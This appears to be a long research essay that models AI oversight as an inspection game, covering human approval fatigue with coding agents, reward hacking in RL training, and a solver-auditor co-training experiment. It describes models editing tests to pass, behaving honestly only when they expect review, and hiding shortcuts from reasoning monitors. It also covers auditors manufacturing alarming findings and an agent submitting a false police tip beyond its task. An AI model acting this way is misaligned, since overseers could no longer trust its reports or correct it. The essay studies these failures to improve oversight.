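The whole benefit disappears if the factories can see the same records. They then know the overseer's estimate and adjust to it, dumping at 10% of their chances when the estimate is 50% and at 5% just after a catch. Every inspection is then worth exactly its cost, so the overseer gains nothing from knowing more and loses 5 a day under all three policies. An overseer that publishes its records to prove that it is keeping a promise to inspect therefore faces a dilemma, because violators could use the same records to see when it is least suspicious.

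Secrecy doesn't help in every model. In a model by the economist Ichihashi, police who can gather information covertly fail to deter any crime, because their ability to identify criminals erodes the deterrent effect of policing. If people can see how much information the police gather, the police choose to remain partly ignorant, which restores some deterrence. Unlike the overseer in the haulier example, who learns only whether it is a dangerous time, Ichihashi's police learn about particular people.

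Tips from the public can make even the myopic policy worthwhile. If factories take 20% of their chances to dump, and neighbours report more than about 13% of the dumping that inspectors miss, then a lack of tips is informative even when nobody is inspecting. The overseer's estimate can then fall below 25% without inspections, and the overseer can save money by skipping them.

Che and colleagues suggest that an overseer with many sites rank them by the highest cost at which inspecting each would still be worthwhile, counting the value of the information gained. A site that looked safe on the last visit drops in the ranking, then may climb again as that result becomes less reliable. This avoids permanently neglecting sites that once looked clean, although the ranking isn't always exactly optimal.

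### People miss what they rarely see

The overseer in these models is always equally alert, but human inspectors are not. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on half of the screens for some people and on only 10% for the others. The second group missed it more often. After a quarter of the screens, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else, and in most of their analyses this mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups.

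Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear on at most 10% of trials, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Some studies have found miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners, though those tasks are also hard for other reasons. One set of experiments tested seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but this also raised the number of false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the problem as stubborn and notes that drivers overlook road hazards more often when hazards are rare.

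In the inspection game, the chance of detection, d, can depend on the violation rate. If factory inspectors miss 40% of violations because they rarely see one, the deterrence threshold rises from 10% to 16.7%, and the equilibrium violation rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. An overseer that is very successful at preventing violations may therefore weaken its own inspections. Planting some fake violations for inspectors to find could help, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

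Something similar happens when people watch a machine that nearly always works. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skills they need for it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises this and later research, including a review that found people pay less attention to automated processes. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people also detect fewer rare signals the longer they have been watching.

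Checking a reliable machine less can be reasonable. If it rarely fails and its failures do little harm, most checks aren't worth the effort, just as an overseer shouldn't inspect when violations are rarer than k/r. The danger is that the machine gets worse, or starts doing riskier work, after people have stopped checking.

### How closely do people supervise AI agents?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer. It traditionally asked its user for permission before many of these actions. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of the requests, and warned of "approval fatigue". By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched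 off.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, which suggests they pay attention to some decisions. However, they may have rejected those plans because they disliked the approach, not because the plans were unsafe.

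An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives stronger evidence. The experimenters paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If factory inspectors caught 13.6% of violations, the overseer would have to inspect 74% of cases to deter dumping. If they caught 5%, even inspecting every case wouldn't be enough.

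The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But in Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

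People were much more vigilant in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who had to approve each action separately allowed 40% of the actions that went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers allowed 86% of the dangerous commands. This fits the research on rare targets, since each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

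### More freedom, more interruptions

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. An Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let it run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Part of the increase may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves rather than from growing trust.

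But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be a better use of attention, since few requests need a decision, but it works less well for actions the user can't undo, such as deleting files without a backup. The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that experienced users catch a larger share of problems, because they may give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often.

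Other research supports the idea that supervision changes form. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and later verify the results. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they trusted the AI. Some had decided that low-priority work wasn't worth evaluating, but others hadn't noticed at the time that they were paying less attention.

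Developers who check the finished code carefully may still give little scrutiny to what an agent does while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited logs of the agents' actions. An agent can expose a password or delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so a developer who finds nothing wrong in the code may have missed such actions.

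Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These are survey answers from volunteers, so they can't show what caused the difference or how often developers in general behave this way.

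### The cost of checking an agent's work

Review takes effort even when people want to do it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said that agents reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as understanding code they hadn't written, as very or extremely demanding. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure, trust and the importance of the task affected how closely people checked. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired.

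Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. Presumably the first system's mistakes were harder to single out for review.

Longer reviews don't necessarily catch more either. In another study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who may assume that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its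 tests.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Even when an AI model does something plainly wrong on a public website, its developer may take a long time to report it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the tip.

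None of these accounts suggests that the model was exploiting weak supervision. It was carrying out tasks on random pages and submitted a form it should have left alone. But until somebody detected the tip, Anthropic's record of that work looked cleaner than it was, and any decision to keep running such tasks relied on that record. In October, Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

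## Does a model under training behave like the inspected party in these games?

A factory manager deciding whether to dump waste weighs the saving against the likely fine. Reinforcement learning (RL) can lead a language model to respond to incentives in a similar way without weighing anything. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If a forbidden shortcut scores better on average than following the rules, training makes the shortcut more common, even if the model intends nothing and doesn't know there is a rule.

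Suppose a coding model earns a reward if a program passes its tests. The model can fix the program or edit the tests so that the broken program passes. Editing the tests is the violation, and the symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | For the factory | For a model in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g | Saving from dumping | Extra reward from an undetected shortcut |
| p | Fine | Reward lost when a review catches the shortcut |
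| v | Share of days with dumping | Share of attempts that use the shortcut |
| m | Share of days with a visit | Share of attempts that someone reviews before the reward is final |
| k | Cost of a visit | Cost of a review, in staff time or computing |
| r | Damage to the river | Harm from a shortcut that nobody catches |

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with built-in loopholes, such as a score that the model could tamper with. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

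The sizes of g and p depend on how well the model can do the task honestly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly, while a "hacking" solution earns the reward every time. Honest work then earns 0.8 on average and the hack earns 1, so g is 0.2. If a hack earns nothing when a reviewer catches it, p is 1 and the deterrence threshold is 20%.

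On a task that the model can't solve, g rises to 1 while p stays at 1, so the threshold is 100%, because a caught shortcut scores the same as an honest failure. To deter the shortcut with fewer reviews, the grader has to score a caught shortcut below an honest failure. The factory's numbers fit such a scheme, with 0 for an honest failure, 1 for an undetected shortcut and −9 for a detected one. The shortcut is most tempting on the hardest tasks, which probably also take the most work to review.

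### From training to the replicator equation

A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its responses. Here it has only two options, so a single number θ can control the policy:

v = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Raising θ makes the shortcut more likely, and the slope dv/dθ is v(1 − v). Compared with always complying, the policy earns an average reward of

J = v(g − p × m)

The simplest training method, gradient ascent, changes θ in proportion to how much a small increase in θ would raise J:

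dθ/dt = v(1 − v)(g − p × m)

Multiplying by the slope dv/dθ gives the change in the violation rate:

dv/dt = v²(1 − v)²(g − p × m)

This is the replicator equation from the section on cycles, except that the factor v(1 − v) appears twice. When the shortcut is rare, it has little effect on the average reward, so θ hardly moves. Geodesic derives the same effect for any number of options, where each option's update is its probability times its advantage (how much better it scores than the average).

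A second method, the natural policy gradient, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's behaviour, not by how much it changes θ. To do this, it divides the gradient by a quantity called the Fisher information, which here equals v(1 − v). That leaves dθ/dt = g − p × m, and so

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(g − p × m)

which is exactly the replicator equation. Both methods make the shortcut more common when m is below g/p and less common when m is above it, but they differ enormously in speed. At the same learning rate, gradient ascent is 4 times slower when v is 50% and about 10,000 times slower when v is 0.01%.

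Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) reach a more general result in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for a response that uses the shortcut and 0 for any other, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. The change in the violation rate is then the covariance of ω and s. This holds for any training method that only reweights responses the model could already give. If ω = 1 + ε × (reward − average reward) for some small ε, the covariance is ε × v(1 − v)(g − p × m), which is the replicator equation in small steps.

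The Price equation only describes a change that has already happened. Forecasting training also requires knowing how ω will change, which depends on the method and on everything else the model is learning.

### How long can a rare shortcut go unnoticed?

Suppose a model handles 100 cases per unit of time and uses a shortcut in 0.01% of them when the overseer cuts the monitoring rate from 10% to 5%. The shortcut is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so training starts to favour it.

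| | Replicator equation | Plain gradient ascent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for v to rise from 0.01% to 1% | 9 | 19,800 |
| Catches expected in that time | 0.1 | 46 |
| Time for v to rise from 1% to 50% | 9 | 220 |
| Catches expected in that time | 7 | 56 |

Under the replicator equation, the violation rate rises a hundredfold while the overseer has only about a 10% chance of catching a violation. The overseer expects its first catch after about 14 units, when the model is using the shortcut in 9.5% of cases, nearly twice the rate at which inspections become worthwhile.

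The times that make gradient ascent look much safer depend on the learning rate, which a developer who found training slow would raise. The shape of the rise doesn't depend on the learning rate. The shortcut stays below 1% for about 99% of the time and then spreads suddenly, so a long period in which it stays rare gives very little evidence of what comes next.

The smooth curves also leave out chance. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi note that replicator dynamics often rely on an approximation that removes the randomness of real training. At 0.01%, the model would use the shortcut about once in 10,000 cases, but the first 9 units contain only about 900 cases. If those were all the training data, there would be a 91% chance that the model never used the shortcut, and training would have nothing to reinforce. With 100,000 cases per unit, the curve would be more realistic, but the overseer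 would then expect about 100 catches instead of 0.1. Anyone counting catches would easily notice 100, though they would be only about 0.2% of the inspections.

Chance also affected the outcome in Geodesic's simulations. From some starting points, the smooth equations led to honest solutions, but a model learning from small random samples sometimes ended up hacking because it happened to try the hack early.

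### A training method that ignores the size of the penalty

Soubki and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the grader scores each answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

That division can undo the effect of a carefully chosen penalty. Suppose seven of eight answers comply and score 0, while the eighth uses the shortcut. If nobody reviews the eighth answer, it scores 1, which GRPO converts to +2.65. If a reviewer catches it, it scores −9, which GRPO converts to −2.65. The converted scores are the same size because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the size of the odd score. While the shortcut is rare, training therefore favours it unless reviewers catch it at least 50% of the time,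 compared with 10% without the division. Increasing the penalty doesn't lower the 50% threshold.

In practice, the other seven scores usually differ too, so the size of the penalty has some effect. But no score in a group of eight can end up below −2.65, which limits the effect of a severe penalty. A developer can restore the original threshold by leaving out the division, as Geodesic does in its simulations.

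### What training never samples

If v is exactly zero, both training equations keep it at zero. Soubki and colleagues make the same point about their simplest simulation, in which a trait that no response shows can neither rise nor fall. In practice, a very low rate often has the same effect. If a model would use a shortcut once in 10 million attempts and training samples a million, there is a 90% chance that the shortcut never appears. A reviewer can't penalise something the model hasn't yet done, so the model may leave training with a tendency that no reviewer has tested.

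Rewarding one behaviour can strengthen another that the grader doesn't score. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training.

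There were four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. When suggestions are right more often than that, following them can be an easier way to earn reward than doing the arithmetic. In the game's terms, g was positive, although nobody had meant to reward a shortcut. An overseer who checked only whether answers were correct would have had no reason to penalise the shortcut.

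### Once the weights are fixed

Developers often deploy a model without continuing to train it. A review may then stop a bad action, but it doesn't make the next one less likely.

Suppose a deployed model takes a shortcut in 3% of cases, and the overseer has the same costs as in the factory example. Reviews aren't worth their cost, and v will stay at 3% if the overseer drops them. If v is 8% instead, the overseer should review every case, and v will stay at 8% however many violations the reviews catch. A model with fixed weights doesn't respond to the review rate, so the overseer can treat it like the weather, which Tsebelis criticised researchers for doing with rational opponents. The game resumes when the developer uses the deployment records to train the next version.

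There are exceptions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that one copy of a model might start pursuing an ambitious goal and pass it on to other copies through persistent memory or shared context, which would let a violation spread without any change in the weights. A model could also adjust to monitoring within a single task if it has learned to work out what a grader rewards and whether it is being graded.

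### Does the model respond to its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether RL makes models do what they believe a grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed the two preferences. If each copy then wrote the kind of code that graders rewarded in its documents, the model was following graders' preferences over the other authority's.

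The reversal rules out some simpler explanations. A model that had only read that graders like list comprehensions might use more of them because the documents brought them to mind, or because it assumed users liked them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. Later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other authorities stayed close to zero. The test also gave sensible results on models with a known history. The gap between the two copies was 86 percentage points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its grader and 33 for the unmodified model.

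In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents taught one copy that graders reward finishing by any means and the other that they reward honesty. This affected the early version's honesty only a little but the late version's a lot.

This is the best evidence here that a trained model can resemble the calculating taxpayer. It suggests that an overseer might deter some deployed models by announcing a monitoring rate, if the models believed it. But Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader's preferences, not about the chance of a check, so they didn't test whether violations stop once that chance reaches g/p. The trend also comes from a single training run.

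Varied training may encourage reward-seeking, a general habit of looking for whatever the grader rewards. Suppose a shortcut works on only one of 100 kinds of task. Under the replicator equation, it gets a hundredth of the reinforcement and takes about 920 units of time to rise from 0.01% to 1%, whereas reward-seeking could do so in about 9. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

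If varied training produces a general habit of pleasing the grader, a lapse in monitoring on one kind of task could raise violations on others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test predictions like this one.

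### When the model can tell who is watching

In the factory example, the inspector's visit is a surprise. But a model may be able to tell a test from real work by small details in the prompt, and OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluations.

Suppose half of a model's tasks look like tests. The overseer reviews 20% of those and 4% of the others. The average monitoring rate is 12%, which is above the threshold. But on the tasks that don't look like tests, a shortcut is still worth 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.6, so training makes it more common there. To prevent this, the monitoring rate has to exceed g/p for every group of cases the model can tell apart.

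Even an imperfect clue about which cases will be reviewed forces the overseer to review more of them. If some detail appears in 90% of the cases that the overseer reviews and in 10% of the rest, the overseer has to review half of all cases to give those without the detail a 10% chance of review. If the model could always tell which cases would be reviewed, no monitoring rate below 100% would be enough.

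Training can't easily remove this kind of conditional honesty, because a model that complies only when it expects a review gets the same reward in reviewed cases as one that always complies. Geodesic illustrates the problem with two "cognitive patterns" that succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere. Whichever pattern is more common at the start becomes dominant, and the training results look the same either way.

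Penalties can also favour hidden violations. Suppose reviewers can find shortcuts only by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it there keeps the gain g and avoids the risk of the penalty p, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts.

The effect resembles that of the factory's hidden pipe. If at first the model mentions 90% of its shortcuts, the chance of detection, d, is 90% and the deterrence threshold is 11.1%. If training lowers that share to 60%, the threshold rises to 16.7%.

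### Reviewers that are weaker than the model

A reviewer may miss a violation simply because the model is more capable than the reviewer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, where a player whose score in a game is 400 points higher should win about 10 times out of 11.

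They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points stronger in general ability. The calculation allows for a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model. Treating the success rates as values of d, with no false alarms and the usual penalty of 10, gives the thresholds below.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate | Deterrence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
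| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 19.3% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% | 74.1% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | 100% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% | None |

These thresholds are rough because winning a whole game isn't the same as detecting one violation. In Backdoor Code, for example, the attacker also loses if its hidden flaw doesn't work. Stronger attackers did better there because more of their flaws worked, not because they hid them better. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and were playing roles.

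The chance of detection doesn't have to fall as models improve. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight with this property.

A developer could also respond to a low d by raising the penalty p. Becker had to count the social cost of punishment, but a penalty in training is only a number. A penalty of 100 would cut all four thresholds to a tenth, leaving none above 11%. Apart from the limit that GRPO imposes, the main obstacle is false alarms. If reviewers wrongly flagged 5% of honest work, the Wargames threshold at a penalty of 100 would be 23%, and training would severely punish honest attempts that looked suspicious.

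Better reviewers can be cheap, though. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to find behaviours they had planted in other models. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that training can lower k without lowering d.

Rosu and Wang's first two attempts to train an auditor failed in a way we would expect from the earlier section on inspectors' bonuses. When the reward depended on how alarming the findings were or on whether the auditor found the planted behaviour, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they kept false alarms rare by including targets with nothing to find.

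### Paying to predict what a model will do

The overseer of an AI model can sometimes run a copy of it to see what it will do, which the overseer of a factory can't do with a manager. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which Alice decides whether to lend money to Bob, whose robot acts for him. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, both gain 20. If it steals the money, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. She can also walk away, which leaves both with 0, or pay 2 to simulate the robot before deciding.

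If the simulation reveals exactly what the robot will do, this is an inspection game. Simulating costs Alice k = 2 and saves her r = 100 whenever the robot would have stolen, so in equilibrium Bob sends a robot that will steal k/r = 2% of the time. Theft gains Bob an extra 80 if Alice doesn't simulate, and being exposed by a simulation lowers his payoff from theft by 100, so she simulates 80% of the time. Lowering k would reduce theft without changing how often she simulates.

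But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so running a copy may reveal only how likely it is to misbehave. If Alice learns only the probability of theft, Bob can send a robot that steals just under 17% of the time, which makes trusting it only slightly better for her than walking away. That gain is too small to cover the cost of simulating, so she stops. Bob then has no reason to be honest, so she refuses to lend.

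Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially, for example by keeping her money in a safer place that earns less. With their payoffs, Bob mostly sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, and sometimes sends one that always steals. He sends the second robot 8% of the time when simulation costs 2, and this share falls in proportion to the cost. Even as the cost approaches zero, the first robot still steals about 12% of the time.

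Bob, who chooses the robot, is the strategic player here. When a developer tests its own model, the closest equivalent to Bob is the training process. It does not plan to exploit the test, but it can still favour a model that misbehaves just rarely enough to pass.

### When the shortcut doesn't pay

So far, g has been positive, but it can be negative if the grader rewards honesty enough. Suppose the model can't do a task and earns 1.5 for admitting it, compared with 1 for an undetected shortcut. Then g is −0.5, and training makes the shortcut rarer even without monitoring. But the grader would have to tell honest admissions from false ones, or the model could learn to claim failure on tasks it could have done.

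Developers also try to instil good behaviour more broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on realistic situations designed to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, here meaning acceptance of human correction. According to OpenAI, where they work, the improvements carried over to situations unlike those in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. Such a model might rarely try a shortcut even when doing so would raise its expected reward, which would make both v and the overseer's workload very small.

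Such values may not survive further training that rewards the shortcut. In Geodesic's example, a model that starts out unlikely to hack first learns to solve tasks honestly. As training continues, it shifts towards the hack, because the hack earns 1 and honest work earns 0.8. Geodesic cautions that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. In the example, reviewing more than 20% of attempts and giving nothing for the hacks caught would be enough to make hacking earn less on average than honest work.

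## What happened when a language model and its auditor were trained together?

When a language model and its reviewer are both models in training, each adapts to the other. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by Rohit Agarwal, Joshua Lin, Mark Braverman and Elad Hazan, reports an experiment with this setup. One copy of a language model, the solver, learned to write programs while a second copy, the auditor, learned to find the bugs in them.

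The theory behind the experiment is the inspection game, with the solver as the inspected party and an auditor that earns r for each bad answer it exposes. The one addition is a charge, c, which the auditor pays for accusing a good answer. At a violation rate of v, an audit is therefore worth

v × r − (1 − v) × c − k

which is zero when

v = (k + c) / (r + c)

Without the charge, the violation rate is the usual k/r, which is 5% with the factory's numbers. A charge of 5 raises it to 10/105, or 9.5%. The charge has the same effect as the bonus for working in the workplace experiments.

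The monitoring rate is still g/p, so a larger penalty reduces auditing without making good answers more common. Agarwal and colleagues credit this result to Tsebelis.

They also allow for accidents and unreliable verdicts. Suppose a solver that aims for a good answer produces a bad one 10% of the time, and a solver that aims for a bad answer produces a good one equally often. The judge who settles each audit detects 80% of bad answers and wrongly condemns 10% of good ones. Without the solver's accidents, the deterrence threshold would be 14.3%, as in the earlier section on imperfect inspections. With them, it rises to 17.9%, because aiming for a good answer now protects the solver less reliably from being condemned.

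Mistakes can also remove the mixed equilibrium. Even if the solver always aims for good answers, 17% of its answers now draw a bad verdict. At a reward of 100 per bad verdict, with k and c both 5, auditing this solver earns the auditor 7.85 on average. The auditor therefore audits everything, and the solver never tries to cheat. But the auditor's reward then comes from accidental bad answers and wrongful verdicts, and someone must pay for an audit of every answer.

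### How the training worked

The solver and the auditor started as copies of the same coding model, which has 7 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Given a programming problem, the solver either writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the program, then either abstains or writes one test that a correct program should pass and this one should fail. The experimenters run that test and also the benchmark's own tests, which show whether the program is correct.

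A violation here is a wrong program that the solver submits instead of abstaining. It needn't involve any deception.

The solver and the auditor took turns training for 75 updates each, while the other model stayed fixed. After each round, a separate program, the controller, scored the pair according to what a human overseer would want. A correct program scored highest, a caught bug scored less, abstaining received a small reward, and a wrong program that the auditor missed received a large penalty.

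The controller then chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. One set rewarded the solver more for abstaining, another punished it more for getting caught, and another rewarded the auditor more for catches. The controller favoured sets that had scored well recently, but it kept trying sets whose performance was still uncertain. The run lasted 80 rounds.

### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer answers

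At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were wrong programs. By the end of the run with changing rewards, that share had fallen to 28.6%. It barely changed when the rewards stayed fixed or when the solver trained without an auditor, except in a side experiment that rewarded the solver for abstaining.

The solver earned 1 for a correct program under every scheme below. Where the rewards changed, the figures are averages over the 80 rounds, weighted by how often the controller chose each set of rewards.

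| Training scheme | Reward for abstaining | Wrong program, not caught | Wrong program, caught | Wrong programs at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver only | 0 | 0 | – | 62.2% |
| Solver only, paid to abstain | 0.1 | 0 | – | 1.0% |
| Fixed binary rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Fixed default rewards | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 59.8% |
| Changing rewards | 0.17 | 0.02 | −1.02 | 28.6% |

Much of the improvement came from the solver learning when not to answer. Agarwal and colleagues blocked it from abstaining to check whether it was skipping the right problems. Its error rate was 86% on the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% on all problems, so it was mostly skipping problems it would have failed.

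The habit carried over to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. On 400 of these problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, against 84.0% for the one trained with fixed binary rewards. But it also abstained much more and solved fewer problems. By the overseer's scoring, it did worse than the original, untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the problems being harder than the mix on which the solver had learned how often to abstain.

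When the solver could not abstain on LiveCodeBench, it failed 85% of the problems, about the same as the untrained model. Training seems to have improved the solver's judgement about when to answer but not its programming, at least on these problems.

### Why the auditor gave up

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor almost stopped working. By round 46, it was abstaining 99.7% of the time.

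The auditor's rewards help explain this. Abstaining earned it 0.05 if the program was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The penalties were 1 for a test that failed a correct program, 0.15 for missing a bug and 2 for an invalid test. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, and the auditor's tests catch 30% of the wrong ones but also fail 30% of the correct ones. The average reward for testing is then slightly negative, even before counting invalid tests, while abstaining earns an average of 0.02.

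Agarwal and colleagues see the collapse as an example of the inspection game's central tension. In their view, as the solver improved, correct programs became common and the auditor no longer had enough reason to inspect. But at the end of training, the solver still submitted wrong programs for about 60% of the held-out problems, so violations never became rare unless it did far better on the training problems. The result looks more like the corner described earlier, where inspecting isn't worthwhile even though violations are common.

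Once the auditor had stopped auditing, the solver had no reason to abstain. An uncaught wrong program earned 0.1, the same as abstaining, so submitting was better if the program had any chance of being right. If the auditor had caught every bug, the solver would have needed a 55% chance of being right to make submitting worthwhile.

The fixed binary rewards failed differently. The auditor kept working, but a wrong program earned the solver 0 whether or not the auditor caught it. So p in the inspection game was zero, and no amount of auditing could have deterred the solver.

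### Did changing the rewards make the difference?

The controller used each of the eight reward sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly identical, from 0.260 to 0.278. The benefit may therefore have come more from the sets' average rewards than from choosing well among them. On average, an uncaught wrong program earned less than abstaining, which wasn't true under either fixed scheme that included an auditor. With those average rewards, a solver that maximized its expected reward would skip any problem it had less than a 16% chance of solving, even if nobody audited its programs.

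Two more runs would help separate these explanations, one that held the average rewards fixed and one that picked among the eight sets at random.

The side experiment gives some reason to think that fixed rewards wouldn't have worked as well. It paid the solver 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program, so a solver that maximised its expected reward would have abstained only when its chance of success was below 10%. The trained solver abstained on 97.5% of problems and therefore made almost no mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues cite several other studies in which a fixed reward for abstaining led to near-universal refusal, so adjusting the rewards during training may have prevented a similar collapse. The result also shows that training can produce behaviour far from what would earn the most reward.

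The default rewards ranked third of eight in the controller's final estimates, which Agarwal and colleagues take as evidence that these rewards were a strong baseline. A commenter on *alignment as equilibrium design*, a post by co-author Hazan (2026), questioned this. The estimate measures how the default rewards did for one round with a pair that had trained mostly on other rewards, so it is little guide to the effect of training on the default rewards for 80 rounds.

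Training the auditor also helped less than the headline result suggests. When the experimenters paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, the final solver scored 0.176 with the untrained auditor and 0.213 with the final one, while the untrained solver scored only 0.085 with the final auditor. Training with a smaller auditor of 3 billion parameters still gave a positive score of 0.17, which is encouraging for overseeing a large model with a smaller one.

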